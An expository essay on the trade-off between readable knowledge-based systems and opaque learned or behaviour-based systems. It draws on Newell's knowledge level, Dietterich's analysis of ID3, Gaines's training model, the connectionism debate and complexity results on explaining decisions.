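# The trade-off between manageable knowledge-based systems and opaque behaviour-based learning systems

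## What knowledge-based, behaviour-based and learned systems are

A knowledge-based system is a computer program that stores facts and rules as explicit statements, separately from the procedure that reasons with them. Engineers have built such programs since the 1970s for tasks such as diagnosing infections and checking orders for computers. A behaviour-based system is usually a robot. Its competence comes from simple control loops that each connect a few sensors to a few motors, without a store of explicit facts and rules. A learned system gets its competence from data or experience instead of from a programmer's instructions. The best-known learned systems are neural networks, in which training adjusts a large set of numbers called weights.

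People often describe the choice among these kinds of system as a trade-off. Explicit statements are manageable because people can read, question and change them. On this view, control loops and weights can do more but are opaque, meaning that nobody can explain, in terms people can understand and use, why the system does what it does. How far that holds depends on what separates the kinds of system and on what "manageable" covers.

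### The knowledge base and the inference engine

Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, introduce knowledge-based systems with two short programs that print the colour of whatever the user names. In the first, each colour is part of an instruction, such as to print "It's white" for snow or "It's green" for grass. The second has one general instruction, which finds a colour and prints it, followed by a list of statements: snow is white, grass consists of vegetation, vegetation is green, and a thing has the colour of whatever it consists of. Both programs give the same answers about snow, grass and sky, including the deliberate mistake that the sky is yellow, but only the second is knowledge-based.

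The list is the knowledge base. The inference engine is the general procedure that draws conclusions from it, and here the programming language, Prolog, supplies one. The list doesn't include the fact that grass is green, but the engine infers it by combining two statements that are there. An engine can work forwards from known facts to new ones, or backwards from a question to the facts that would answer it. Suppose a knowledge base holds that a patient is allergic to one drug, and that anyone allergic to that drug is also allergic to a second. Searching for the patient's name beside the second drug would find nothing, but an engine can infer the allergy, which a doctor needs to know about before prescribing that drug.

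Brachman and Levesque define a knowledge-based system using a hypothesis by the computer scientist Brian Smith, which has two conditions. Outside observers must be able to read certain structures in the system as statements of what it knows, and those same structures must cause the behaviour that shows the knowledge. A manual in a drawer next to the machine would meet the first condition but not the second.

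The colour program shows the benefits that Brachman and Levesque list. A user can trace the output "green" to the statement about vegetation, correct the sky's colour to blue by changing one line, add canaries, or use the same facts for a new task, such as listing every white thing. But Brachman and Levesque also concede that spreading the knowledge through specialised procedures, as the other program does, "almost always achieves better performance". So a small version of the trade-off already exists between two hand-written programs that do no learning.

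Some rules in real knowledge-based systems are closer to instructions than to facts. R1 was a program that Digital Equipment Corporation used to complete and check customers' orders for its VAX computers. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) gives one of R1's rules in rough English: if the current job is to put modules into a backplane (the board they plug into), and the program has settled which module to try, and some further conditions hold, then start checking the panel space for a multiplexer. This rule is mainly an instruction about what to do next, but it still counts as explicit because it stands on its own and a person can read it.

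Bobrow and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between knowledge-based systems and other programs is imprecise. An ordinary payroll program contains a good deal of knowledge about tax, but its programmers have fixed in advance how the program will use it. An employee can't use it to find out how two more deductions would change their tax bill unless someone recodes it. Bobrow and colleagues therefore reserve "knowledge-based" for programs with an explicit knowledge base and some flexibility in its use, and they accept that explicitness is a matter of degree. Mycin, a medical program of the 1970s, had readable rules linking symptoms to diseases but no model of how a disease causes a symptom. The doctors who supplied the rules knew the reasons for them, but the program didn't include those reasons.

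### Control loops without a store of facts

The Roomba, a robot floor cleaner that went on sale in 2002, works without any of this. Its inventor, Joe Jones, explains in *Don't Fear the Robot* (2020) that the core of its program needs only two behaviours. Cruise ignores every sensor and constantly signals the motors to drive forward. Escape reads two switches on the front bumper. It sends a command to spin right if the left switch closes and to spin left if the right one closes, and it picks a side arbitrarily if both close at once. When Cruise and Escape send commands at the same time, a piece of code called an arbiter passes on Escape's, which has the higher priority. Given enough time, the robot covers the floor this way.

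Nothing in that program represents the room, the furniture or the robot's position. Around 2000, a sensor system that could track position would have added more than $1,000 to the robot's cost. Rodney Brooks wrote in *Integrated Systems Based on Behaviors*, "Knowledge is not explicit in behavior-based approaches." His MIT laboratory built robots in this style and borrowed from Pattie Maes's work on selecting actions.

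The two-behaviour program isn't opaque, since anyone can understand it in about a minute. But its owner cannot give it information, such as that the hall is already clean, because neither Cruise nor Escape has a place for it.

### What training leaves behind

A neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and outputs a signal that depends on the total. The simplest kind, a threshold unit, outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a fixed number and "no" otherwise. Training runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. To make a spam filter, people label a collection of emails as spam or not spam, and training fits the weights to those labels without anyone writing rules for what makes an email spam.

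Where a network stores its knowledge depends on its design. The most straightforward design gives each thing its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation and note that it is easy to understand because the layout of the network mirrors the layout of what it holds. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many items. Geoffrey Hinton explains in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* that changing the weights to take in something new about one concept also affects other concepts with similar patterns. He presents this as an advantage because the network generalises automatically, but it also makes it hard to change one fact without affecting others.

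Not all learned systems store what they learn as weights. *Induction of Decision Trees* (Quinlan, 1986) distinguishes programs that improve by adjusting internal parameters from programs that acquire structured knowledge, such as rules. Quinlan's program, ID3, is of the second kind. It takes classified examples and produces a decision tree, a branching series of questions with a classification at the end of each branch.

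The illustration in the paper has 14 Saturday mornings, each with an outlook, a temperature, a humidity and a note on whether it is windy. Nine of them suit some unspecified activity and five do not. ID3 has to choose which question to ask first, and it picks the one that removes the most uncertainty about the verdict. For a group with p suitable and n unsuitable mornings, where P = p/(p+n) and N = n/(p+n), the uncertainty in bits is

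I(p, n) = −P log₂ P − N log₂ N

For nine and five that comes to 0.940. Sorting the mornings by outlook reduces the average to 0.694, a gain of 0.246. The gain is only 0.151 for humidity, 0.048 for wind and 0.029 for temperature, so ID3 puts outlook at the top of the tree and repeats the procedure within each branch. The finished tree does not use temperature and fits in one sentence: go if it is overcast, sunny with normal humidity, or raining without wind.

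Anyone can read that tree, even though no person wrote it. Quinlan says that people had used programs of this family to build knowledge-based systems "of a simple kind". They did so because interviews with an expert typically yielded a few rules per person per day, while a complex task might need hundreds or thousands.

### Two contrasts in one

The usual opposition between knowledge-based and learned systems therefore conflates two questions. One is whether people wrote the system's competence or training produced it. The other is whether that competence consists of explicit statements or is spread over many interacting parts, and systems exist with all four combinations of answers.

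| | Explicit statements | Distributed over interacting parts |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | R1's rules for completing computer orders | The Roomba's Cruise and Escape behaviours |
| Learned from data | ID3's decision tree for Saturday mornings | A neural network trained to filter spam |

The term "distributed" is a little loose for the Roomba, which has no patterns of activity over units in Hinton's sense. It still applies because the Roomba's ability to cover a floor comes from both behaviours together.

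Official definitions also mix the questions of origin and form. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide AI techniques into machine learning, which learns from data, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which use rules, facts and relationships encoded by human experts. They define the first group by where its knowledge comes from and the second mostly by the form that knowledge takes. They list inductive logic programming as a knowledge-based approach, although it learns logical rules from examples.

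R1 and a modern neural network differ in both where their knowledge comes from and how it is stored, and usually in size and task too. If the network proves harder to manage, comparing the two cannot show whether the cause is learning or distributed storage. Comparing a learned tree with a learned network on the same data is a much better test.

### Knowledge as something an observer ascribes

A more basic question is whether a system without a knowledge base has knowledge at all. Allen Newell (1980) addressed it in *The Knowledge Level*, the first presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, which the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published in 1982. Engineers already described a computer at several levels, such as its circuits, its logic and its program. Newell called the program level, with its data structures and the processes that work on them, the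 symbol level, and proposed another level above it, the knowledge level.

At the knowledge level, a system is an agent with a body that can act, some goals and some knowledge. This description includes no internal structure or mechanism. The agent's behaviour follows one law, the principle of rationality: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. People routinely reason this way about each other. If a man's friend knows the address of a restaurant and has promised to meet him there, he can expect her to come without having a theory of how her brain works.

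Newell then defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent such that the principle of rationality yields the agent's behaviour. He argued that knowledge is not a structure inside the machine, because no finite structure could be large enough. In a chess position, for example, an observer could ask whether the queen can take the pawn now, or next move, or if the bishop moves, or if the rook is ever captured. An observer who does not know how the player's processing works can set no limit on the questions that might bear on the player's next move. The player actually has a finite set of symbols and some processes that generate answers as needed. Newell summarised this as "Representation = Knowledge + Access", where access takes time and effort, more for some parts of the knowledge than for others.

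On this definition a knowledge base is one way of storing knowledge, and the difference between R1 and a neural network lies at the symbol level. Either may have knowledge, to the extent that ascribing it predicts what the system does. Not every ascription meets this condition. Jones reports that people who say what a Roomba is thinking invariably credit it with intentions and intricate plans. Someone who believes the robot has the goal of a clean floor and knows where the crumbs are will expect it to head for them, but it will quite often drive the other way. Brachman and Levesque similarly warn that talk of a program's beliefs can fool users into thinking it knows more than it does.

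Newell considered the existence of the knowledge level a scientific hypothesis that could be "dead wrong", not just a way of speaking. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had described a very similar "intentional stance", but Newell objected that Dennett made it depend on the observer.

Newell also called the knowledge level only an approximation, and a "radically incomplete" one. His example is Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a princess must signal to her lover which of two doors to open. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other a beautiful rival whom he will have to marry. An observer could know everything the princess knows and wants and still be unable to say which door she chose. More ordinary failures come from limits on processing. An observer using the principle of rationality assumes that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. This works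 well for predicting that a man can find the bedroom in his own house, but poorly for predicting whether he remembers a telephone number he has just looked up. In such cases, Newell held, one has to examine how the system works at the symbol level. Thomas Dietterich and Brian Gaines later extended the scheme to systems that learn, where this is harder because the symbol level of a trained network is a large set of weights that an observer may be unable to interpret.

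### Five tasks, and a door

"Manageable" covers several jobs, and a system can be good for one and bad for another. It helps to separate five.

- Inspect: find out what the system holds on some matter by looking inside it.
- Explain: give a true account of why it produced a particular output.
- Predict: say in advance what it will do in a case nobody has tried.
- Correct: change one thing it gets wrong and leave the rest as it was.
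- Verify: show that it meets a requirement in every case the requirement covers.

Brachman and Levesque list explanation and correction among the benefits of knowledge-based systems, more or less assume that such systems can be inspected, and don't mention verification. Newell's knowledge level is a way to predict a system's behaviour without inspecting its internals. The Roomba is the reverse case, because its two behaviours are trivial to inspect but its path across a cluttered room is very hard to predict.

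A toy example shows how correction can go differently in a rule and in a set of weights. A door should open if a visitor has a badge (b), unless someone has reported the badge stolen (s). As a rule this is one line: open if b and not s. A threshold unit can do the same job. Let b and s be 1 when true and 0 when false, and open the door if

b − 1.5s > 0.5

The door opens for a good badge, which gives 1, but stays shut for a stolen badge, which gives −0.5, and for anyone without a badge.

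Now the building's manager adds an exception: a guard may clear the holder of a stolen badge (g). The rule gains one condition and becomes "open if b, and either not s or g". The obvious repair to the unit is a new term that cancels the penalty for a stolen badge:

b − 1.5s + 1.5g > 0.5

This fixes the case, since a stolen badge with clearance now gives 1. The repaired unit gets seven of the eight possible combinations of b, s and g right. It gets the other wrong: when a visitor has a guard's clearance but no badge and no theft report, the total is 1.5 and the door opens.

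No other weight on g would have helped. To admit the cleared holder of a stolen badge, the weight must be more than 1; to keep out the cleared visitor with no badge, it must be at most 0.5. A correct unit does exist:

2b − s + g > 1

Every number in it differs from the original. Some of the difference is only scale, since halving everything gives b − 0.5s + 0.5g > 0.5, with the original badge weight and threshold. But the weight on s has still changed from −1.5 to −0.5, so the engineer has to change the weight on theft to add a fact about guards.

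Someone editing the rule can make the same mistake. If they hastily wrote "open if b and not s, or if g", the visitor without a badge would still get in. Unlike with the unit, though, a colleague reading the line has a fair chance of spotting the mistake. The unit is no worse than the rule for some tasks. With three inputs, someone can verify either version by trying all eight cases, although with thirty inputs there would be more than a billion.

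The unit's behaviour does not show how easily it can be changed. Before the exception, any theft penalty of 0.5 or more would have produced the same behaviour at the door, and training could have stopped at any of those values. If it had stopped at 0.75 instead of 1.5, adding one term, +0.4g, would have handled the guard correctly in all eight cases.

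## Theoretical arguments about predicting a system from what it knows

If an observer could use Newell's knowledge level to predict learned systems, the opacity of their weights would matter much less. Newell did not discuss learning, but Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, examined the question a few years later. He found that the method works for some learning programs and fails for others, including ID3, even though its decision trees are easy to read.

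### Three kinds of learning program

Dietterich (1986), in *Learning at the Knowledge Level*, asked whether a learning program's knowledge changes when it learns, and whether an observer can predict its behaviour, including any such change, from what it knows and what people tell it. He later rewrote the analysis with simpler examples as *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*.

In the rewritten version, the observer establishes what a program knows by imagining that it has unlimited time and memory before it acts. The program has learned something at the knowledge level only if its behaviour under those conditions would differ from before, so getting faster does not count.

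Explanation-based generalization makes a program faster. In Dietterich's example, a program starts with a theory from which it can prove, for any two objects, whether one can safely go on top of the other, but the proofs are slow. Suppose someone shows it a safe pair, with an object of volume 3 and density 2 on top of one of volume 5 and density 4. The program proves that the pair is safe and keeps the part of the proof that applies to other pairs, which is that x can go on y if x's volume times its density is less than y's (here, 6 is less than 20). From then on it does two multiplications instead of a long proof. It gives the same answers it would have given before with enough time, so an observer can predict them from the original theory. Dietterich calls this symbol level learning because only the program's internal workings change.

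Prolog, the language of Brachman and Levesque's colour program, can accept new facts between questions. If someone enters that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man, Prolog will confirm that Socrates is mortal. It will not confirm that Homer is mortal until someone adds that Homer is a man. That addition increases its knowledge, and an observer can say exactly how by working out what follows from the old and new facts together. Dietterich calls this determined knowledge level learning.

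This is also how people correct a knowledge base, so the Prolog case supports the claim that knowledge bases are manageable. But the support is a little weaker than it looks, because Dietterich leaves out negation as failure, a standard feature of Prolog by which the program treats anything it cannot prove as false. With this feature, adding a fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. For example, if a rule opens a door for any badge that nobody has reported stolen, adding a report that a badge was stolen overturns the conclusion that the door should open for it.

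ID3 is an example of what Dietterich calls non-determined knowledge level learning. Its knowledge changes, but an observer cannot predict how.

### Pretty and ugly objects

In Dietterich's illustration, ID3 has to classify objects as pretty or ugly. Each object is red or black, small or large, and a circle or a square. At first, the only training example is a small red square, which is pretty. ID3 builds the smallest tree that fits, which has no questions and labels everything pretty. Then someone adds a large black square, which is ugly, and runs ID3 again.

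The tree now has to ask a question. On Quinlan's measure, one pretty object and one ugly object leave one bit of uncertainty. Asking about colour removes all of it, and so does asking about size. Asking about shape removes none, since both objects are squares. ID3 picks colour in Dietterich's session, but he points out that it could just as well have picked size. The choice makes a difference to half of all possible objects:

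| Object | If the tree asks about colour | If the tree asks about size |
|---|---|---|
| Small and red | Pretty | Pretty |
| Large and black | Ugly | Ugly |
| Large and red | Pretty | Ugly |
| Small and black | Ugly | Pretty |

Nothing ID3 has learned about the world favours either tree. Even if an observer credits it with knowing that colour, size and shape together determine whether an object is pretty, its training examples cover only two of the eight combinations, which leaves 64 ways to label the other six.

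To predict the tree, the observer has to look at how ID3 works. It prefers the smallest tree that fits the examples, and some detail of the program breaks ties. Researchers call such a preference a bias. This bias concerns the form of trees, not what makes objects pretty, so it isn't knowledge in Newell's sense.

Dietterich tested whether the observer could save the method by crediting ID3 with more knowledge at the start. If ID3 already knew that either everything is pretty or everything is ugly, its conclusion would follow logically from the red square, but the black square would then contradict what it knew.

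Dietterich's 1986 paper gives a more realistic case. AQ11, another program that learns rules from examples, used 290 diseased soybean plants to derive rules for diagnosing 15 diseases. To present those rules as deductions, an observer would have to say that AQ11 had known something about soybeans all along, and likewise for every other subject people tried it on, which Dietterich thought absurd. He conjectured, without proof, that no single set of logical axioms could replace any of the usual biases. He conceded an exception for programs that can consider only a finite list of rules. An observer can credit such a program with knowing that one of the rules is right, and the examples then rule out the others. This exception doesn't cover the pretty objects, because ID3 chooses colour before the examples have ruled out size.

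The tree ID3 produces is readable. Once ID3 has selected colour, anyone can ascribe to it the belief that red things are pretty and black things ugly, and predict every classification it will make until the next round of training. The unpredictable part was induction, the step from particular examples to a general rule. Induction is therefore a source of difficulty separate from distributed storage. Dietterich's classes depend only on behaviour, so a neural network trained on examples belongs in the same class as ID3. The network's bias comes partly from its architecture. Other classifications depend on the form of storage, and Kocabas, in *A review of learning*, puts neural networks at a separate "device level". Someone who trains a network faces both difficulties, because they cannot foresee what training will produce and may be unable to read it afterwards.

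Induction makes it harder to correct a system by adding examples. After training on the red square, ID3 classifies a large black circle as pretty. After training on the black square, it classifies the same circle as ugly, although nobody has given it any information about circles. An engineer who adds a fact to the simple Prolog program can work out every other answer that will change, but one who adds an example to ID3's training set has to run ID3 to find out. The engineer could still edit the finished tree by hand, which is an advantage of the tree over a network.

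Inductive learners are also harder to verify. The original theory in the stacking program defines the right answers, so engineers can check the faster version against it. An inductive learner has no such standard, because people use it when they don't already have the answer. Dietterich thought researchers could either extend the principle of rationality with a theory of plausible reasoning, probably based on probability, or give up on methods that are rational everywhere and look for ones that work in particular environments. Leslie Valiant's 1984 criterion of "probably approximately correct" learning takes the second approach. Given some assumptions about the rule to be found, a mathematician can prove that a learner will, with high probability, find a rule that is nearly right. The guarantee limits how often the rule will be wrong, but doesn't identify which objects it will get wrong.

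Dietterich's argument assumes that knowledge works like logic and that a system knows whatever it could deduce with unlimited resources. On this view, a beginner who has just learned the rules of chess has the same knowledge as a grandmaster, because with unlimited time the beginner could work out the perfect game. Schmalhofer, Aitken and Bourne, in *Beyond the Knowledge Level*, consider this a serious fault in knowledge-level descriptions. Dietterich had noticed the problem himself and proposed treating the grandmaster as two systems, one that knows the rules and one that recognises good and bad positions. Only the recogniser has gained knowledge. This gives a sensible answer, but whether a system has learned anything can then depend on where the observer draws its boundary. Schmalhofer and colleagues think such repairs don't address the underlying problem.

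The result about ID3 does not depend on unlimited resources, though. With two training examples and eight possible objects, ID3 has very little to compute, and more computation would not make colour a better choice than size.

### Knowledge as a shorthand for allocating work

In 1997, Brian Gaines of the University of Calgary argued that people ascribe knowledge to each other because they depend on each other to get things done and need to keep track of who can do what. His *Knowledge Management in Societies of Intelligent Adaptive Agents* treats knowledge as a state variable that one agent attributes to another. A state variable is a quantity in a model that stands for the effect of a system's past on its future behaviour, and it need not match any part of the system. In a companion paper, *Knowledge Level Modeling of Agents, Organizations and Technologies*, Gaines warns that a model can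 predict a black box well and still reveal very little about what is inside.

A record of what each worker knows is shorter than a list of every task each worker can do. Suppose a task t requires a set of knowledge items K(t), and an agent a has the set K(a). The agent can do the task if K(t) is contained in K(a). With n items there are 2ⁿ possible sets, so n yes-or-no entries can represent up to 2ⁿ task profiles, meaning full lists of the tasks an agent can do. Ten items can represent up to 1,024 profiles. A manager who learns that someone has seven of the ten items can infer that they can do every task that needs only those seven, which may cover up to 128 kinds of task. The record saves less if few of the combinations correspond to real tasks.

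The shorthand works only under certain conditions, and Gaines sets out four:

- Stable competence: there is a definite answer to whether an agent can do a given task.
- A shared order of difficulty: anyone who can do a harder task can do the easier ones below it, and the order is much the same for all agents.
- Generation: agents can derive new knowledge from what they have in a principled way, as in logical deduction.
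- Composition: an observer can derive what a team knows from what its members know and how they work together.

Gaines calls the conditions on individual agents strong, but thinks they hold well enough for people, who treat the exceptions as anomalies. Each of the four conditions is less likely to hold for learned systems.

Any learner violates stable competence, so Gaines replaces it with the weaker condition that competence never shrinks. ID3 violates that condition too. Suppose that small things are actually pretty and large things ugly. After the red square, ID3 labels everything pretty and is right about all the small objects. After the black square, its tree tests colour and gets the small black objects wrong. It is right about four of the eight combinations both times, but not the same four. A correct example can therefore make a learner lose a competence, even if its tree remains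 readable throughout. Neural networks face the same risk for an additional reason, described by Hinton, which is that changing the weights for one concept also affects similar concepts.

Predictions based on the order of difficulty fail when people assume that the same tasks are easy or hard for a machine as for them. A clerk who can separate spam from ordinary mail can also do the easier task of separating invoices from personal letters, but a network trained only to filter spam can't. Similarly, a Roomba can cover a whole floor but can't go and clean one spot that its owner points out, which a person would find easier. A group of similar networks might still have its own order of difficulty, but a manager would have to find it by testing them, not from experience with people.

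A knowledge-based system has an inference engine for generation. A network has no separate engine, so it is not guaranteed to draw the conclusion that follows from two things it gets right. Composition is harder to test. Gaines admits that it may be irrefutable in practice, because when a team that seems to know enough fails at a task, people keep the assumption and say that the members couldn't work together. It is hard even to begin testing composition in a network with distributed representations, because a single unit may have no simple piece of knowledge of its own.

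Gaines also shows that attributing knowledge to an agent can change how much knowledge it has. He calculated what would happen to two agents who started out equal, learned by solving problems, and lived in a society that sent more problems to whichever had done better. One agent soon had all the knowledge, while the other levelled off at about 36% of it, and chance determined which agent came out ahead. An observer who said that the successful agent got more work because of its greater knowledge would be right, but would have missed that the extra work had produced that advantage.

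### Training a learner without knowing its state

If several of those conditions fail, a manager may have no reliable account of what a learner knows. Gaines argues that the learner can still be trained well. The trainer only has to watch how often it succeeds, and make the tasks harder when it succeeds too often and easier when it fails too often.

His model is simple enough to work through. Suppose the learner knows any given item with probability p. When a task needs an item that it lacks, it guesses the item with probability q. It can therefore supply any one item with probability r = p + (1 − p)q. A task of difficulty d needs d items, so the success rate is

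P = rᵈ

If the learner succeeds, it keeps all the items it guessed, and if it fails, it learns nothing. The average number of items it learns per task is

L = d(1 − p)q rᵈ⁻¹

At any given moment p and q are fixed, and the trainer can vary only d. Since d = ln P / ln r, L is a constant times −P ln P. The learner has nothing to learn from very easy tasks and almost never completes very hard ones. L is highest in between, at P = 1/e, or about 37% success.

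This target does not depend on p or q, so the trainer doesn't need to know them. If q is one half, the best tasks need three or four items each when the learner knows half the items, and 19 or 20 when it knows 90% of them. A trainer who keeps the success rate near 37% will make that adjustment without finding out what the learner knows. In Gaines's calculation for a body of 25 items, training this way took half as long as training at the best fixed difficulty.

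The target also leaves plenty of room for error, more than Gaines reports. He states that learning falls to half its maximum speed at success rates of 80% and 20%. His formula does give about 49% of the maximum at 80% success, but it gives about 87% at 20%. The speed falls to half at success rates of roughly 79% and 7%. A trainer who follows this model should therefore worry more about tasks that are too easy than about tasks that are too hard.

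The figure of 37% assumes that the learner learns nothing from failure. Neural networks usually do learn from failure, because their errors determine how the weights change in training. Experiments by Gaines in the 1960s and 1970s also support the broader point. With this kind of adjustment, both people and learning machines could quickly master tasks that they could hardly learn at a fixed difficulty. Gaines also found that verbal instructions shortened the training of perceptrons, an early type of neural network, much as they did for people. Learned systems can thus sometimes take in explicit statements, even though they do not store them as such.

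This method does not directly help with any of the five tasks that make up manageability. A trainer can raise a learner's competence without being able to inspect the learner, explain an answer, correct a particular mistake or verify anything. The trainer can predict how often the learner will succeed, but not in which cases. Gaines notes that someone who knows the learner's state can do better by choosing tasks that suit that state.

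### Whether a description in symbols can be exact

An observer might instead watch a trained network and write down rules that describe what it does. In 1988 cognitive scientists were arguing over whether such rules could ever be exact, as part of a debate about connectionism, the view that neural networks are the right way to model the human mind.

*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) distinguishes two levels of description. The conceptual level uses the concepts that people consciously think with, while the subconceptual level uses the activity of individual units. In a model of English past tenses, for example, the conceptual description has words such as "go" and "went". The units respond to finer features of sound, such as a rounded sound between one made at the front of the mouth and one made at the back, and each word is a large pattern of activity over these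 features. Smolensky hypothesizes that a complete, formal and precise account of intuitive thinking is generally feasible only at the subconceptual level. He compares conceptual descriptions to classical mechanics, which works well for many purposes but only approximates the exact laws of quantum mechanics.

Smolensky makes an exception for people who are consciously following rules, such as beginners applying a textbook's instructions, whose behaviour a symbolic description can match quite closely. He argues that people write knowledge down as rules because anyone can access a written rule, different people can check that they reach the same conclusion from it, and a novice can apply it without experience. Laws and company procedures are written as rules for the same reasons. An expert's intuition has none of these properties. On this account, the qualities that make a knowledge base manageable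 come from the needs of groups of people, and there is no reason to expect them in whatever produces skilled behaviour.

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), took the opposite side. Their main argument is that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think one thing can also think others with related content. A person who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog. A mind that builds thoughts out of reusable parts, as a language builds sentences, would have this property automatically, whereas a network could have one of these thoughts without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that the mind works on structured symbols, and that neural networks may describe the machinery that runs the symbols, as circuits describe the machinery that runs a program. They object that Smolensky's finer features also represent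 things and so merely "slice them thinner".

McLaughlin (2009) sets out the dilemma this argument poses for connectionists in *Systematicity redux*. If their networks cannot explain systematicity, they are inadequate as a theory of the mind, but if they explain it by implementing a language of thought, they are not an alternative to one. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) replied to Fodor and Pylyshyn that they had wrongly assumed connectionists do without structured representations, when many had already tried to build them into networks.

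The two positions have different consequences for predicting a network. If a network implements a symbolic program exactly, an observer who has the program can ignore the weights, as a programmer ignores transistors. If Smolensky is right, any set of readable rules will have some errors that nobody can remove without examining the individual units. He does not say how large the errors would be or where they would occur. He calls his position a hypothesis and expected that assessing it would take at least a decade. Fodor and Pylyshyn start from the premise that human thought is systematic, but a network trained to filter spam may not be. Neither argument can settle whether a particular artificial network has an exact symbolic description.

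Some systems do behave as a symbolic description predicts. The threshold unit in the earlier door example followed its original rule in every case. But units with different theft penalties fitted that rule equally well, and a repair that worked for one would have failed for another. A symbolic description can therefore be good enough to predict a system and still be a poor guide to correcting it.

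Neural networks are also hard to fit into Newell's scheme, in which any system with a knowledge level has a symbol level beneath it. Andrew Basden (2001) points out in *The Knowledge Level – A Philosophical Enrichment for the Next Twenty Years* that neural networks can give results that make sense as knowledge even though the symbol level seems to be missing. People often call the weights the symbol level, but this does little to help an observer understand the system because, on Smolensky's account, the individual units do not stand for anything the observer has a word for.

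### Knowledge as a description of a system in its setting

In *The Knowledge Level Reinterpreted*, William Clancey (1989) argues that a knowledge-level description is an observer's account of how a system and its surroundings interact over time, not of anything stored inside the system. He thought most of his colleagues had misunderstood this.

Clancey gives the example of tennis elbow. A doctor can't explain it by looking only at the patient's body or only at the tennis court, because it results from a long history of interaction between the two. Clancey also describes a computer at Stanford that crashed every autumn because the first October rains wet the telephone lines to Santa Cruz, which then overloaded the machine with spurious signals. A complete diagram of the computer would not have revealed the fault, and Clancey writes that such problems "aren't fixed by swapping boards."

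The Roomba fits this view well, because its apparent knowledge of how to cover a floor depends on the room's walls as well as on the robot. The Escape behaviour turns the robot only when it hits something, so in an empty car park the Cruise behaviour would drive it in a straight line until it reached the edge or the battery ran out. Similarly, whether ID3's preference for small trees leads to good rules depends on whether simple rules are true of the objects it is applied to, which is why Dietterich suggested judging learning methods by environment.

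This supports the conclusion that a prediction based on what a system knows is reliable only in settings like the one where the observer formed it. Schmalhofer and colleagues similarly think engineers should describe a system afresh whenever they move it into a new context.

Clancey goes further and claims that human experts have no stored representations of their knowledge. On his view, an engineer who interviews an expert is building a new model, often the first, rather than copying one from the expert's head. He asserts this more than he proves it in his short essay. The claim is about people and doesn't apply to the finished program, whose knowledge base does contain stored statements that cause its behaviour. Clancey's view also implies that users can judge a knowledge base as a model of some part of the world. For example, users of a medical program can check whether its diagnosis accounts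 for all the symptoms that need explaining, as well as whether it names the right disease.

Even so, a readable rule can fail in a new setting without any sign of it in the text. The rule for the door opens it for any badge that nobody has reported stolen. That keeps thieves out of a building where people report thefts promptly, but the same rule would let them into a building where nobody does.

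## Mathematical results on the cost of explaining and checking a system

Trying every case can find failures that a rule's text does not reveal, but each additional yes-or-no input doubles the number of cases. For a large system, it therefore matters whether a computer can answer a question without trying them all. Complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that classifies questions by how much work they take to answer, has settled this for several questions about both rules and networks.

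### Easy and hard questions

Theorists count a question as easy, or in the class P, if some method answers it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the system's size. If the power is two, doubling the system's size quadruples the time.

Suppose a building has several hundred rules, each of which opens the door under certain conditions, and the manager wants to know whether any combination of circumstances leaves it shut. A computer can quickly test a proposed combination against every rule. Finding one that leaves the door shut is much harder, because it has to break at least one condition in every rule. This question is NP-complete. NP is the class of questions for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes", and the NP-complete ones are the hardest in it, since a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for every question in NP. Most researchers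 believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. Checking the opposite claim, that the door always opens, is coNP-complete. One counterexample refutes the claim, but nobody knows of a form of short evidence that could confirm it whenever it is true.

The class Σ₂ ("sigma two") is one level above NP. For example, the manager might ask whether any set of k facts about a visitor guarantees the decision, regardless of the other facts. Even checking a proposed set is hard, because it requires showing that no combination of the remaining facts would change the decision. Questions about how many cases have a given result belong to the class #P, and theorists expect the hardest of them to be harder than those in Σ₂.

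### Three questions about one decision

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used these classes to test the common opinion that decision trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks. They imagine a journal that uses a program to reject papers, and an author who demands an explanation. The author could ask for any of three things:

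- The smallest change: how few features of the paper would have to be different for the program to accept it?
- The smallest sufficient reason: how few of its features settle the decision, whatever the others are? An answer might be that the paper has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 point.
- The number of completions: if the author fixes some features, how many ways of filling in the others lead to acceptance?

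All three questions can be answered by hand for the door rule, which requires a badge and either no theft report or a guard's clearance. Take a visitor with a badge, no theft report and no clearance, for whom the door opens. The smallest change is one fact, since either removing the badge or adding a theft report would shut the door. No single fact is a sufficient reason, because a theft report could still shut the door to someone with a badge, and the door never opens without one. The badge and the lack of a theft report are enough together, with or without clearance, so the smallest sufficient reason has two facts. If the manager fixes only the badge, there are four completions, and the door opens in three of them.

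This search would take far too long with a hundred inputs, but a threshold unit allows a shortcut. In the correct unit for the door, 2b − s + g > 1, the facts in the visitor's favour can be ranked by weight, with the badge worth 2 and the lack of a theft report worth 1. The badge is sufficient if the total exceeds 1 even when the other inputs have their worst values. That total is 2 − 1 + 0 = 1, which is too low. Adding the next fact in the ranking raises the worst total to 2, so the door opens. This takes one ranking and two sums instead of a search, and the same method works for a thousand inputs.

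The results cover decision diagrams (decision trees whose branches may rejoin), single threshold units and networks with several layers:

| Question | Decision diagram | Threshold unit | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest change | Easy (P) | Easy (P) | NP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Easy (P) | Σ₂-complete |
| Check a proposed sufficient reason | Easy (P) | Easy (P) | coNP-complete |
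| Count completions | Easy (P) | #P-complete | #P-complete |

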